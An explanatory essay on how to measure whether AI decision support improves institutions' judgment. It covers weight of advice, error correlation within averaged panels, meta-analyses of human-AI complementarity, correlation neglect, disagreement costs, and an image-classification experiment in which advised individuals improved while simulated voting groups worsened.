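# Measuring Whether AI Decision Support Improves the Judgment of Institutions

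## What it means to measure an institution's judgment

Decision support is any system that gives a person a score, a recommendation or a comment on a case but leaves the decision to that person. A clinic may use software that comments on a doctor's notes before the patient leaves. A court may give its judges a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing, and a screening programme may check every X-ray with software that marks suspicious areas. An institution is a body whose output combines many people's judgments over many cases under shared rules. Examples include clinic networks, courts, panels and groups of forecasters who publish one joint figure.

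Most tests of AI advice compare a person who has the tool with a person who does not. This comparison does not establish whether the institution decides better. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda that grew out of a 2025 workshop, separates the individual level from the organisational one because studies of single human-AI pairs may miss feedback and side effects inside an organisation.

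The line between supporting a decision and making it is less clear than the definition suggests. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), organisations use AI to sort incoming cases, propose options and summarise long documents, and once proposals routinely arrive with a plausible justification, the support begins to work as delegated judgment, even though a person still signs the decision. A study therefore has to observe what people do with the advice, since this cannot be learned from the institution's formal rules.

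### Four measurements on one panel

Suppose a school district has three officials who forecast each spring how many pupils will enrol at each school in the autumn. The district averages their forecasts and hires teachers accordingly. It then buys an AI tool. Each official now writes down a first forecast, sees the tool's forecast (the same one for all three) and submits a final forecast.

A researcher could measure four things. Uptake is how far the officials move their forecasts towards the tool's. Per-user accuracy is how close each official's final figure comes to the true enrolment, averaged over the officials. Complementarity means that the officials and the tool do better together than either does alone. The institutional outcome is what the district as a whole produces, which is first the averaged forecast and later whether classes have a teacher.

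A good result on one of these measurements can easily accompany a poor result on another. An official may follow a bad tool faithfully, in which case uptake is high but accuracy falls. Her accuracy may also improve without any complementarity, if she does better with the tool than without it but still worse than the tool on its own.

For yes-or-no decisions, researchers usually measure uptake by counting. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) includes a study that counted how often people agreed with right AI outputs, rejected wrong ones, agreed with wrong ones and rejected right ones. An override, meaning a decision that goes against the AI's recommendation, can be a rejection of either a wrong output or a right one, so the number of overrides is not very informative without knowing how many were of each kind.

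### The weight of advice

For numerical estimates there is a finer measure of uptake:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In an example from *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022), a person first estimates 150, receives the advice 163 and settles on 155. The person moved 5 of the 13 units between the first estimate and the advice, so the weight given to the advice is 5/13, or 0.38. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means they moved halfway to it, and 1 means they adopted it.

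The measure belongs to an experimental design called the judge-adviser system, which the psychologists Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley introduced in 1995 to study how people use advice from other people. A "judge" answers a question, sees an adviser's answer and then answers the question again. Researchers later put algorithms in the adviser's place. *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information* (Cillo, Sessa and colleagues, 2026) used the design to compare advice from algorithms, human experts and systems that combine the two.

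The formula has no value when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. A person who moves away from the advice gets a negative weight, and one who overshoots it gets a weight above 1. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) dropped the undefined cases and excluded weights above 2 or below −1. Other researchers reset every negative weight to zero, which raises the average slightly and makes people look more receptive to advice than they were.

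A more serious limitation is that an average weight can hide different behaviour. Himmelstein and Budescu model advice-taking as a choice between declining the advice, adopting it and compromising. An average of 0.4 among ten people may mean that all ten moved four tenths of the way to the tool's estimate, or that four copied it and six ignored it. In the second case four members now hold the same estimate, which matters for a body that pools its members' estimates.

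The weight people give to advice also doesn't show whether they were wise to move towards it. Bogert and colleagues asked people to estimate the size of crowds in photographs and found that they moved further towards a figure labelled as an algorithm's than towards one labelled as the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first two of their three experiments the advice was always correct, so following it more closely could only help, but advice outside the laboratory has no such guarantee.

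### When a group averages its estimates

The school district averages three figures, and for averages there is an exact relation between the accuracy of the members and the accuracy of the group:

group's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the estimates

The variance is the average squared difference between each estimate and the group's mean. To derive the formula, we write each person's error as the sum of two differences, one between their estimate and the group's mean and the other between the group's mean and the truth. We then square this sum and average over the people. The cross term drops out because differences from a mean add up to zero, so the average individual squared error equals the variance plus the group's squared error. Rearranging gives the formula.

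Suppose the true enrolment at one school is 100. The officials' first forecasts are 80, 100 and 120. The tool's forecast is 90, and each official moves halfway towards it, so the weight of advice is 0.5.

| | Before the advice | After the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 80, 100, 120 | 85, 95, 105 |
| Average individual squared error | 266.7 | 91.7 |
| Variance of the estimates | 266.7 | 66.7 |
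| Group's average | 100 | 95 |
| Group's squared error | 0 | 25 |

After the tool's advice, the officials' average individual squared error fell by about two thirds, but the district's forecast went from exactly right to five pupils short. Before the advice, one official was too low by as much as another was too high, so their errors cancelled. The tool drew everyone towards the same slightly low figure, so their errors cancelled less. The general name for this problem is error correlation, the degree to which different judges, human or AI, are wrong in the same direction on the same cases.

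The average gets worse even if we leave out the middle official, who had been exactly right and is now 5 off. The other two officials' forecasts move from 80 and 120 to 85 and 105. Both forecasts improve, but their average falls from 100 to 95.

The result for complementarity also differs between individual officials and the panel. The tool's own squared error is 100. The officials' average squared error is 266.7 without the tool and 91.7 with it, so they do better with the tool than either they or the tool do alone, which is complementarity by the usual test. The panel fails this test because its error with the tool (25) is lower than the tool's but higher than the panel's without it.

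The example is built to show that this can happen. It says nothing about how often it does, and a different starting point reverses the result. If the first forecasts are 70, 80 and 90 and the tool again says 90, moving halfway gives 80, 85 and 90. The average individual squared error falls from 466.7 to 241.7, and the group's falls too, from 400 to 225. When all members move the same fraction of the way towards one figure, the group's average moves by that fraction as well, so the group can get worse only if the tool is further from the truth than the group's average was. In the first example the tool was 10 off, which beat two of the three officials and lost to the three of them together. Anyone who had tested it against officials one at a time would have recommended it. (How much weight a group should give such a tool is a further question, which depends on how the errors of the people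 and the tool relate.)

In *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994), Krogh and Vedelsby derived the identity for groups of neural networks, in a more general form that lets some members count for more than others. They observed that a million identical networks hold no more information than one. They also pointed out that the variance can be calculated without knowing the truth. The district can therefore see in spring whether its officials have begun to agree more than they used to, even though it has to wait until autumn to learn its error.

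Agreement of this kind is ambiguous, though, and the formula doesn't imply that people should be kept apart. *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* points out that the identity always holds, so it cannot by itself show that diversity helps. Adding a wildly wrong fourth official would raise both the variance and the average individual error, and only data can show which would rise more.

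Some of the data come from experiments that used other people's estimates as advice. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them factual questions, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Everyone answered each question five times and earned money for coming close to the truth. Between rounds, participants saw the others' answers, the average answer, or nothing, depending on the question. Seeing the answers sharply reduced the spread of the estimates without clearly reducing the group's error.

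The psychologist Simon Farrell correctly objected that the individuals in this experiment had become more accurate. In *Reply to Farrell*, Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) answered that, by the identity, the average individual error has to fall if the group's error stays constant and the spread shrinks. Participants earned more because of their individual gains, but an outsider who wanted one good estimate from the group was hardly better served than before.

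A group's measured error also depends on how it combines its estimates. The first guesses about the murders had an ordinary mean of 838, because a few people guessed enormously high. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms and so reduces the effect of very high guesses, was 174. The true figure was 198. Lorenz and colleagues therefore measured group error on the logarithmic scale, where the identity also holds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the distribution of first estimates explains much of whether talking helps. Groups whose first guesses had a long tail of very high values were more likely to improve after exchanging estimates. In those experiments people influenced one another. An AI that shows everyone the same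 figure resembles a single very influential member, but experiments with AI have to test this analogy.

The identity also applies only to squared error and averaged estimates. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, prove related results for several other measures of error. Panels that decide by majority vote need a different calculation.

Many institutions assign each case to one person instead of averaging several judgments. In most courts one judge hears a given bail case, and in most clinics one clinician sees a given patient. If the school district assigned each school to one official at random, its expected squared error would be the average of the officials' individual squared errors, and the same tool with the same uptake would cut it from 266.7 to 91.7. The smaller spread would be an advantage here, since a school's staffing would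 depend less on which official got the file. The effect of a tool on an institution therefore depends on how the institution turns its members' judgments into decisions, and a measurement that ignores this step can get even the direction of the effect wrong.

### Process, outcome and the other aims of an institution

A school district can forecast pupil numbers more accurately and still not put a teacher in a classroom. A process measure describes how people made or recorded a decision, such as whether officials checked the number of new homes near the school or how highly an outside reviewer rates their written reasons. An outcome measure describes what happened afterwards to the people the decision was about, such as how many pupils were in overcrowded classes in October.

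The distinction comes from medicine, where Avedis Donabedian, a physician and researcher, proposed in 1966 to judge the quality of care by structure, process and outcome. Structure means the resources in place, such as staff, equipment or, today, an AI tool. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality uses the same three classes to compare health-care organisations (*Types of Health Care Quality Measures*). According to *Do hospitalist physicians improve the quality of inpatient care delivery?*, Donabedian's scheme holds that good structures should promote good processes, and good processes should lead to better outcomes. Both links are hypotheses, and a good process may not lead to a good outcome if, for example, the district forecasts perfectly but finds no teachers to hire, or a clinician chooses the right drug for a patient who cannot afford it.

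Process measures are still attractive, partly because they can need far fewer cases. A trial needs roughly 350 independent cases in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of decisions that reviewers call adequate, at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about 5,300 in each arm to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 4% to 3% in some bad outcome. Outcomes also arrive late and have many other causes. But *Global elective breast- and colorectal cancer surgery performance backlogs* quotes Donabedian's view that evaluations of process are "less stable and less final" than evaluations of outcome. AI adds a new difficulty, because a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes will raise the ratings of the notes even if every patient gets the same treatment as before.

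Outcome measures also have gaps, because some decisions prevent anyone from observing the outcome. When a court detains a defendant, for example, it never learns how that person would have behaved if released. Researchers call this problem selective labels.

People also want more than accuracy from an institution. The American Medical Association's 1984 definition of high-quality care included timeliness, patient participation and efficient use of resources alongside health outcomes, according to *Primary care team and its association with quality of care*. The World Health Organization's framework, as summarized in *Patient Satisfaction with Primary Health Care*, adds responsiveness and fairness in financing. Courts also ought to do more than decide accurately. They should treat like cases alike, decide within a reasonable time and give reasons that the losing side can contest.

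An institution may therefore have good reason to adopt a tool that does not change its accuracy. If the three officials finish in a week instead of a month, the district can advertise its posts before neighbouring districts do. It is harder to establish whether the tool has saved time overall, because work can shift to other people. For example, a fast forecast may leave head teachers rearranging classes all September, and the study may not count their hours. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes recording what happens after people use an AI system or stop using it, including delay, rework and burdens shifted to others.

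The aims can also conflict. A tool that always forecasts ten pupils too few at schools in poor neighbourhoods is consistent, and if those schools are a small part of the district, it may still improve average accuracy. But it is unfair, and parents who discover the pattern will have reason to doubt later forecasts, even correct ones. There is no formula for how many overcrowded classes a month of saved time is worth. The district has to decide that itself, preferably before it knows which of its measures the tool has improved.

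## Experiments with one person and one AI adviser

Most of what researchers know about AI advice comes from experiments that test people one at a time. Each participant works through a set of cases, such as photographs to classify or patients to diagnose, and the researchers compare scores with and without the AI's advice. Some researchers also score the AI on its own, which they need to do to test whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone (complementarity).

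### The average result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that reported how well people performed alone, with the AI, and how well the AI performed alone. Many experiments had several conditions or performance measures, so they yielded 370 effect sizes in total.

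The effect size here is Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means one group scored half a standard deviation better than the other on average.

| Comparison group for people with AI | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
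| The better of the two, decision tasks only | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, creation tasks only | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The top two rows may look contradictory because they compare results from the same experiments with different baselines. In one experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and people who saw the AI's answers were right 69% of the time. The advice raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points but left them 4 points below the AI. The same researchers also asked people to classify photographs of birds, using the same interface and an equally accurate AI. People scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI's help, which was better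 than either people or the AI did alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. A simpler possible explanation is that a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied, so the combined score tends to start from the person's own level and rise somewhat. A modest rise is enough to beat both the person alone and the AI alone when the person was already ahead, but may not be enough when the AI was ahead. The pooled data can't separate these explanations.

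The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options. Decision tasks made up about 85% of the effect sizes. Creation tasks, such as writing a text, showed a gain that could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. In most decision tasks, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments divided the work between them in advance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

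The right baseline depends on what the institution could do instead. If the law requires a judge to decide, the AI cannot decide alone, so the relevant comparison is with unaided people. An institution that could let the AI decide alone should use the stricter baseline, which is the better of the person and the AI working separately. But it has to know in advance which is better, whereas researchers in these experiments found out afterwards. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people, so the first row should be read with some caution. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two.

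Most of these experiments predate the wide use of generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative systems, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. They obtained 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The pattern therefore held even though the technology had changed greatly and almost all the studies were different.

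The second estimate, however, rests on far less evidence. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, so the rest cannot show whether the person added anything to the AI. Experiments that divided the work between people and AI had better results on both comparisons, but they may also differ from the others in other ways.

### Whether participants had a chance to learn

A person can only learn when to trust an adviser by finding out when the adviser was right. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) checked whether participants in the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis could find this out. The typical study consisted of one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies had conditions with such feedback.

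Compared with whichever did better alone, people or AI, the effect was slightly positive with feedback (g = 0.12, interval −0.28 to 0.34) and slightly negative without it (g = −0.17, interval −0.37 to 0.00). This is weak evidence that feedback matters. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than its rival, was only 2.4 in favour of a difference.

The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its answers. Explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss (−0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11), and explanations with feedback with an apparent gain (0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48). The Bayes factor for a difference was 21. This might be why explanations seemed useless on average in the original analysis. People may believe a plausible explanation whether or not the answer is right, and they may need to see the right answers to learn which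 explanations to believe.

But the group with both explanations and feedback contained just 24 effect sizes, and no study had assigned feedback at random. Studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, although the direction of the results held when Berger and colleagues adjusted for the study characteristics recorded in the original analysis. Most studies also reported only an average over all cases, including early ones that participants judged before they had learned anything, so the benefit of feedback could be larger than these estimates.

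Even if feedback works as well as Berger and colleagues hope, many institutions cannot supply it. A participant in an experiment can see the right answer a second after classifying a bird, but a radiologist may wait months to learn whether a shadow was a tumour. Judges get no feedback on the defendants they detain, because of selective labels. An experiment with instant feedback may therefore overstate how well radiologists and judges would learn to use the tool.

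### Clinicians who trailed the model in six settings

*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) applied both baselines to individual medical judgments. It reanalysed 8,723 reads, each one clinician's judgment of one case, from a study of chest X-rays and another of melanoma, a skin cancer. Clinicians had judged the same cases with and without AI support, and the data also included the model's own prediction for each case.

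The score for each read was 1 − (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of disease and y is 1 if the patient has it and 0 otherwise. A clinician who states a probability of 0.8 for a patient who has the disease scores 0.96.

The data covered six settings, which differed in details such as whether the radiologist knew the patient's history. In every setting, clinicians with AI scored higher on average than clinicians without it, but lower than the model alone. For melanoma, the AI raised clinicians' scores by 0.084 without explanations and by 0.071 with them, leaving clinicians 0.021 and 0.033 below the model, respectively. For chest X-rays, the gains ranged from 0.002 to 0.019 and the shortfalls from 0.014 to 0.025. Two of the four X-ray gains were small enough to be due to chance. The shortfalls were between 1.9 and 3.2 times their standard errors, so the evidence that clinicians with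 AI scored below the model is at least as strong as the evidence that the model helped them.

A hospital that compared only clinicians with and without the tool would have seen an improvement all six times. It is harder to say whether the hospital should then hand the reading to the model. The model only had to give a probability for a single diagnosis, which is a small part of a clinician's work, and the clinicians knew each case was part of a study. Some clinicians also saw the same case more than once and may have remembered it.

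People and AI can also do better together than either does alone. Khosravi and Huo cite a programming benchmark, designed for collaboration, on which an AI agent alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, people alone solved 18.89%, and the two together solved 31.11%.

Once an institution adopts an AI tool, it records only what its staff decide with the AI, so it no longer has baselines for how well the staff or the AI would do alone. Khosravi and Huo propose estimating these baselines by having a person alone or the AI alone repeat a random sample of cases. The institution sets and records the probability of repeating each case, so that it can later give more weight to the kinds of case it rarely repeated. It spends more of its budget on whichever comparison is harder to settle. In simulations where one comparison was clearly harder, this method established that the combination beat both baselines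 in 77% of runs, against 65% for a standard method. When the two comparisons were about equally hard, the standard method did better.

### New information and double counting

Why would a clinician with good advice do worse than the adviser? Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, split the effect of advice into two parts:

reduction in the person's expected error = value of the AI's new information − loss from using it badly

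The value of the new information is the reduction in expected error that an ideal reasoner would get from seeing the AI's output in addition to what the person already knows. It can't be negative, since an ideal reasoner could always ignore the AI. The loss from bad use measures how far the person's actual decision is from the ideal reasoner's, which for squared error is the average squared distance between them. Advice harms the person exactly when this loss is larger than the value of the information.

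One of their examples shows how much it matters whether the information is new. Suppose that 1 patient in 1,000 has a disease, and that a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. A flag from one of them raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, because there are so many healthy patients that most flags are false. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the probability rises to 83.1%.

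Suppose instead that the AI looks at the same X-ray as the doctor and always flags the same patients. Its flag adds no information, so the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who treated the flag as an independent second opinion would put the probability at 83.1% and might start a treatment that the patient very likely doesn't need. Treating the AI's advice as independent of evidence one already has, when it isn't, is called correlation neglect.

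Amin and colleagues model the less extreme cases by treating knowledge as a collection of clues. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Suppose a doctor is estimating a quantity from ten equally good clues, and her general knowledge of such patients is worth another ten. The AI reports the average of five clues, four of which the doctor already has, so the overlap is 0.8. Their formulas give the following results, scaled so that the expected squared error from general knowledge alone is 1.

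| Who estimates | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| The AI alone | 0.667 |
| The doctor alone | 0.500 |
| The doctor with the AI, using it ideally | 0.493 |
| The doctor with the AI, treating it as independent | 0.528 |

The AI's new information improves the doctor's judgment by 0.007, but the double counting worsens it by 0.035, so the advice makes her judgment worse overall.

In this model, a person who neglects correlation still benefits from any AI if the overlap is below one half. Above one half, a weak AI does harm, but a stronger one can help until the overlap reaches a second limit, which is 0.75 for this doctor. Beyond that limit, the doctor with the AI never beats both the doctor alone and the AI alone, however good the AI is. The overlap may stay much the same as AI improves, because a better model that draws on the same kind of records picks up old and new clues in roughly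 constant proportions. A higher benchmark score may therefore be a poor guide to how much the model will help an expert. If people never learn to correct for the overlap, a strong enough AI does better alone than a person it advises.

That last result assumes that the person makes only one mistake and otherwise knows how accurate the AI is, but real experts make other mistakes. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists treated the predictions as independent of their own information, as the model assumes, but also gave the predictions too little weight. These two errors can partly offset each other. In the example above, the ideal weight on the AI's figure is about 0.07, but the doctor who neglects correlation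 gives it 0.2, so some distrust of the AI would have improved her estimate.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist using AI. They found no average benefit from AI help, while Khosravi and Huo report small gains for X-rays, though two of those four gains could be due to chance. The two results are probably not independent, because Alex Moehring, one of Agarwal's co-authors, was the lead author of the dataset of radiologists' readings that Khosravi and Huo used.

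*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) proves that accuracy alone does not guarantee complementarity, which also depends on the correlation between the person's errors and the model's. Overlapping evidence is one source of this correlation. On a range of real forecasting benchmarks, current models did not meet the conditions for a gain, and prompts designed to make them err in the opposite direction from people helped little.

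### The cost of disagreement

All of these comparisons leave out the time an expert who disagrees with the AI spends working out who is right. Institutions do take this kind of extra work into account. For example, images are read more accurately when a second radiologist also reads them, but most US providers have not adopted double reading because of the expense.

Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, subtract this cost from the benefit:

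added value = loss from unaided decisions − loss from final decisions − cost of reconciling disagreements

The last term is the number of times the AI contradicts the expert, multiplied by a weight that the organisation sets. If this weight is 0.1 of a wrong decision, ten contradictions count as much as one error. Suppose a doctor makes 290 errors in 1,000 cases, and an AI contradicts her 200 times and reduces the errors to 275. The advice prevents 15 errors, but the contradictions count as 20, so the hospital is worse off by the equivalent of 5 errors, even though a trial that measured only accuracy would have reported a success.

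Wolczynski and colleagues then simulated experts who diagnosed heart disease, approved loans or predicted which employees would leave. An AI that commented on every case could lower the total value even when it was more accurate than the expert. This happened for heart disease, where the AI was right 78% of the time and the expert 71%. When the expert was right 83% of the time, the same AI lowered the total value even if nothing was deducted for disagreements.

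They also built an adviser that stays silent when it expects the drawbacks of its advice to outweigh the benefits. It needs estimates of where the expert errs and how likely the expert is to accept each piece of advice. In one simulation, the expert judged 90% of male patients and 60% of female patients correctly, and was highly confident about both groups. Although most patients were men, 65% of the adviser's advice concerned women, and it added more value than the AI that always commented.

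These experts were computer models. Wolczynski and colleagues specified their errors and reactions to advice, partly on the basis of earlier experiments. The results show that ignoring the burden of disagreement can reverse a verdict, but they don't measure that burden in any real clinic. There is little direct evidence on time. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) could pool only three studies, which gave an average difference of 0.4 minutes, with an interval from about 4 minutes saved to 5 minutes lost.

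### What a one-person experiment leaves out

Averaging the participants' scores measures per-user accuracy but not how correlated their errors are. If the AI leads forty participants to the same wrong answer, the average falls by as much as it would for forty unrelated errors, even though a panel could have outvoted many of the unrelated ones.

The experiments also don't test different rules for turning judgments into a decision, because the person always sees the advice and has the last word. Institutions have other options. Berger and colleagues note that complementarity is well documented when people and AI judge separately and a formula combines their answers. An institution could also use a hybrid confirmation tree, in which a second person decides only when the first person and the AI disagree. The poor average in the experiments is therefore evidence about one way of using AI, and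 the same people and the same AI might do better under another. In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) say that studies of human–AI teams should also consider the composition of the team, the division of roles and continuing training.

Participants in an experiment also have no queue of people waiting to see them. Suppose patients arrive at a clinic every 12 minutes and consultations take 10 minutes, on average. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with random arrivals and consultations of varying length, the average wait settles at 50 minutes. If reading the AI's comments adds one minute to each consultation, the average wait rises to about two hours. A real clinic closes in the evening before waits grow that long, but some patients may go home unseen. A fixed penalty for each disagreement, as in the calculation by Wolczynski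 and colleagues, doesn't capture this effect because the harm of an extra minute depends on how busy the clinic already is.

Finally, the experiments usually end when the participant answers. A false alarm, for example, counts as one error, although in a clinic it may take up a specialist's appointment that another patient needed. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their 2026 estimates do not establish how working with AI affects learning, skill retention or organisational performance.

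## An experiment in which individuals improved and simulated groups did worse

An experiment on single users can provide evidence about groups if all participants judge the same cases, because researchers can combine their answers afterwards. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues did this in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (2021) by having people classify photographs. AI advice made individuals more accurate, but in simulations, groups of advised people did worse than groups of people who worked without AI. The Borg of the title are cyborgs in *Star Trek* who are very capable but have no individuality.

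### The task and the individual results

Each participant sorted 100 photographs into ten classes. The classes could be hard to tell apart (several breeds of dog, for example), so each came with its name and 13 sample pictures. The AI, a 2016 image-recognition network called Inception v3, classified 77 of the 100 photographs correctly.

The researchers recruited 458 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to three conditions. In the first, 146 people worked alone. In the second, 160 people saw the class the AI recommended. In the third, 152 people saw the recommendation and the AI's certainty, the probability the network gave to its recommended class. Everyone earned five cents per correct answer and saw their results only at the end, so nobody could learn during the task when the AI tended to be wrong.

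Two of the original authors, Fügener and Gupta, later reused these data with Dominik Walzner in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans* (2025), which examines when an AI should replace people, advise them or leave them alone. According to the online appendix, compared with the average person working alone, the AI alone was 8.9 percentage points more accurate and people who saw its recommendations were 11.7 points more accurate. Since the AI scored 77%, people scored about 68% alone and 80% with advice.

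Advised people did better than both unadvised people and the AI, which meets the strict definition of complementarity. Most experiments on decision tasks do not find this. A buyer who looked only at results for individual users would have had good reason to adopt the tool.

### What people know that the AI does not

Fügener and colleagues use the term "unique human knowledge" for what people know that an AI does not. In this task, a person shows it by correctly classifying a photograph that the AI gets wrong. The AI made 23 errors, so people could show such knowledge on only those 23 photographs.

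Advice can raise a person's accuracy while reducing her unique knowledge, meaning what she gets right and the AI gets wrong. The AI classified 77 of 100 photographs correctly. Suppose a person working alone gets 56 of those 77 right and 12 of the other 23, for a total of 68. With the AI's advice, she gets 73 of the 77 right but accepts some of its wrong answers, and gets only 7 of the 23. Her total rises to 80, while her unique knowledge falls from 12 photographs to 7. (The totals match the experiment, but the split is invented.) Fügener and colleagues found this pattern in their data. With advice, individual accuracy rose, but people's answers became more alike and unique human knowledge fell.

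An earlier experiment by the same team suggests how valuable the lost knowledge can be. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI*, used a task of the same design, on which the AI again scored 77% and people alone scored 72%. The researchers paired the AI with each of 146 people who had seen no advice. They used the AI's answer when its certainty was at least 0.717, the average accuracy of unaided people, and the person's answer otherwise. The pairs averaged 87%, and only three did worse than the AI alone.

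One person's independent answers therefore added ten points to the AI's score, whereas advised people in the later experiment scored only about three points higher than the AI. The comparison is rough because the participants were different. The score also depends on who chooses which photographs to pass on. When people could pass photographs to the AI, they averaged only 74%, largely because they kept many hard ones they mistook for easy ones.

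### Why a vote can get worse

The squared-error identity shows how a group's average estimate can become less accurate even as its members' own estimates improve. In this experiment, the group has to choose one of ten classes, so it needs a voting rule, such as choosing the most common answer.

Suppose ten people classify two photographs. On the first, seven choose the right class without advice. The AI recommends the right class, and with its advice nine choose it. The majority is right either way, so the two extra correct votes don't change the group's answer.

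The second photograph is harder. Without advice, 4 people choose the right breed of dog, and the other 6 spread their votes over four wrong breeds, none of which gets more than 2 votes. The group is right although most of its members are wrong. The AI now recommends one of the wrong breeds that had 2 votes. Three people switch to it, including one who had been right. The wrong breed then wins by 5 votes to 3.

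Over the two photographs, the members' average accuracy rises from 55% to 60%, but the group goes from two correct answers to one. Much of the help that individuals get from good advice comes on cases the group would have got right anyway. Bad advice can hurt a group more than its members, because it concentrates wrong votes on one answer when they would otherwise be split among several.

### The simulated groups

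To find out how groups would do with the real answers, the researchers drew people at random from one condition, combined their answers to each photograph and checked the result. The 2025 appendix reports such simulations for groups of one to ten people. It summarises them with straight lines that relate a group's accuracy to the AI's certainty, *s*. For ten people, the lines are:

accuracy without advice = 0.75 + 0.15*s*

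accuracy with advice = 0.20 + 0.83*s*

The results look like those of a vote in which the most common answer wins and ties are broken at random. Two people do about as well as one, as expected under this rule, because any disagreement between two people is a tie.

The following table applies the lines to a certainty of 0.77, assuming that the AI's average certainty was close to its accuracy. The coefficients are rounded, so each figure may be off by about a point.

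| People in the group | No advice | Recommendation only | Recommendation and certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 81% | 80% |
| 3 | 76% | 84% | 85% |
| 5 | 82% | 84% | 86% |
| 7 | 84% | 83% | 87% |
| 10 | 87% | 84% | 87% |

Increasing group size from one person to ten adds 19 points without advice but only 3 with the AI's recommendation, and groups of three already have nearly all of that 3-point gain. Unadvised groups catch up with advised ones at about seven people and are about 3 points ahead at ten.

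The abstract of the 2021 study describes groups with AI as "far less effective" than groups without it. These later figures don't support so strong a claim for groups of up to ten, because the average loss is modest and small groups, such as a panel of three, still gain from the AI's advice.

The averages hide much larger effects in both directions, however. The next table uses the same lines for three levels of certainty.

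| AI's certainty | One person, no advice | One person, advice | Ten people, no advice | Ten people, advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 56% | 54% | 81% | 53% |
| 0.60 | 63% | 68% | 84% | 70% |
| 0.95 | 73% | 94% | 89% | 99% |

The middle row is the most instructive. When the AI's certainty is 0.60, advice makes a single person about 6 points more accurate and a group of ten about 14 points less accurate. At 0.40, ten advised people do no better than one, so nine of them contribute nothing. At 0.95, even the group of ten benefits. (Straight lines are only a rough fit, especially at low certainty, but differences of this size are unlikely to come from rounding.)

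Advice helps above the certainty at which the two lines cross, which is about 0.47 for one person, 0.61 for a group of three, 0.75 for five and 0.81 for ten. An institution that tested the AI on individuals would set the threshold for showing advice far too low for a panel of ten.

### Changing who gets advice, and when

As a remedy, Fügener and colleagues' 2021 study proposed advice tailored to each recipient. They report that this personalised advice performed well for both individuals and simulated groups.

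The first version of this idea did not go far enough for large groups, because the right amount of advice also depends on how many people will vote. *Managing AI Advice in Crowd Decision-Making* (Walzner, Fuegener and Gupta, 2022) showed with a theoretical model and numerical experiments that the harm from wrong advice grows relative to the benefit of right advice as the crowd gets larger, so larger crowds should see less advice. The paper also introduced a personalisation rule that takes crowd size into account. In a test with people classifying images, the rule reduced the damage from wrong advice and raised the crowd's accuracy. The rising crossing points above show the same relationship in the 2019 data.

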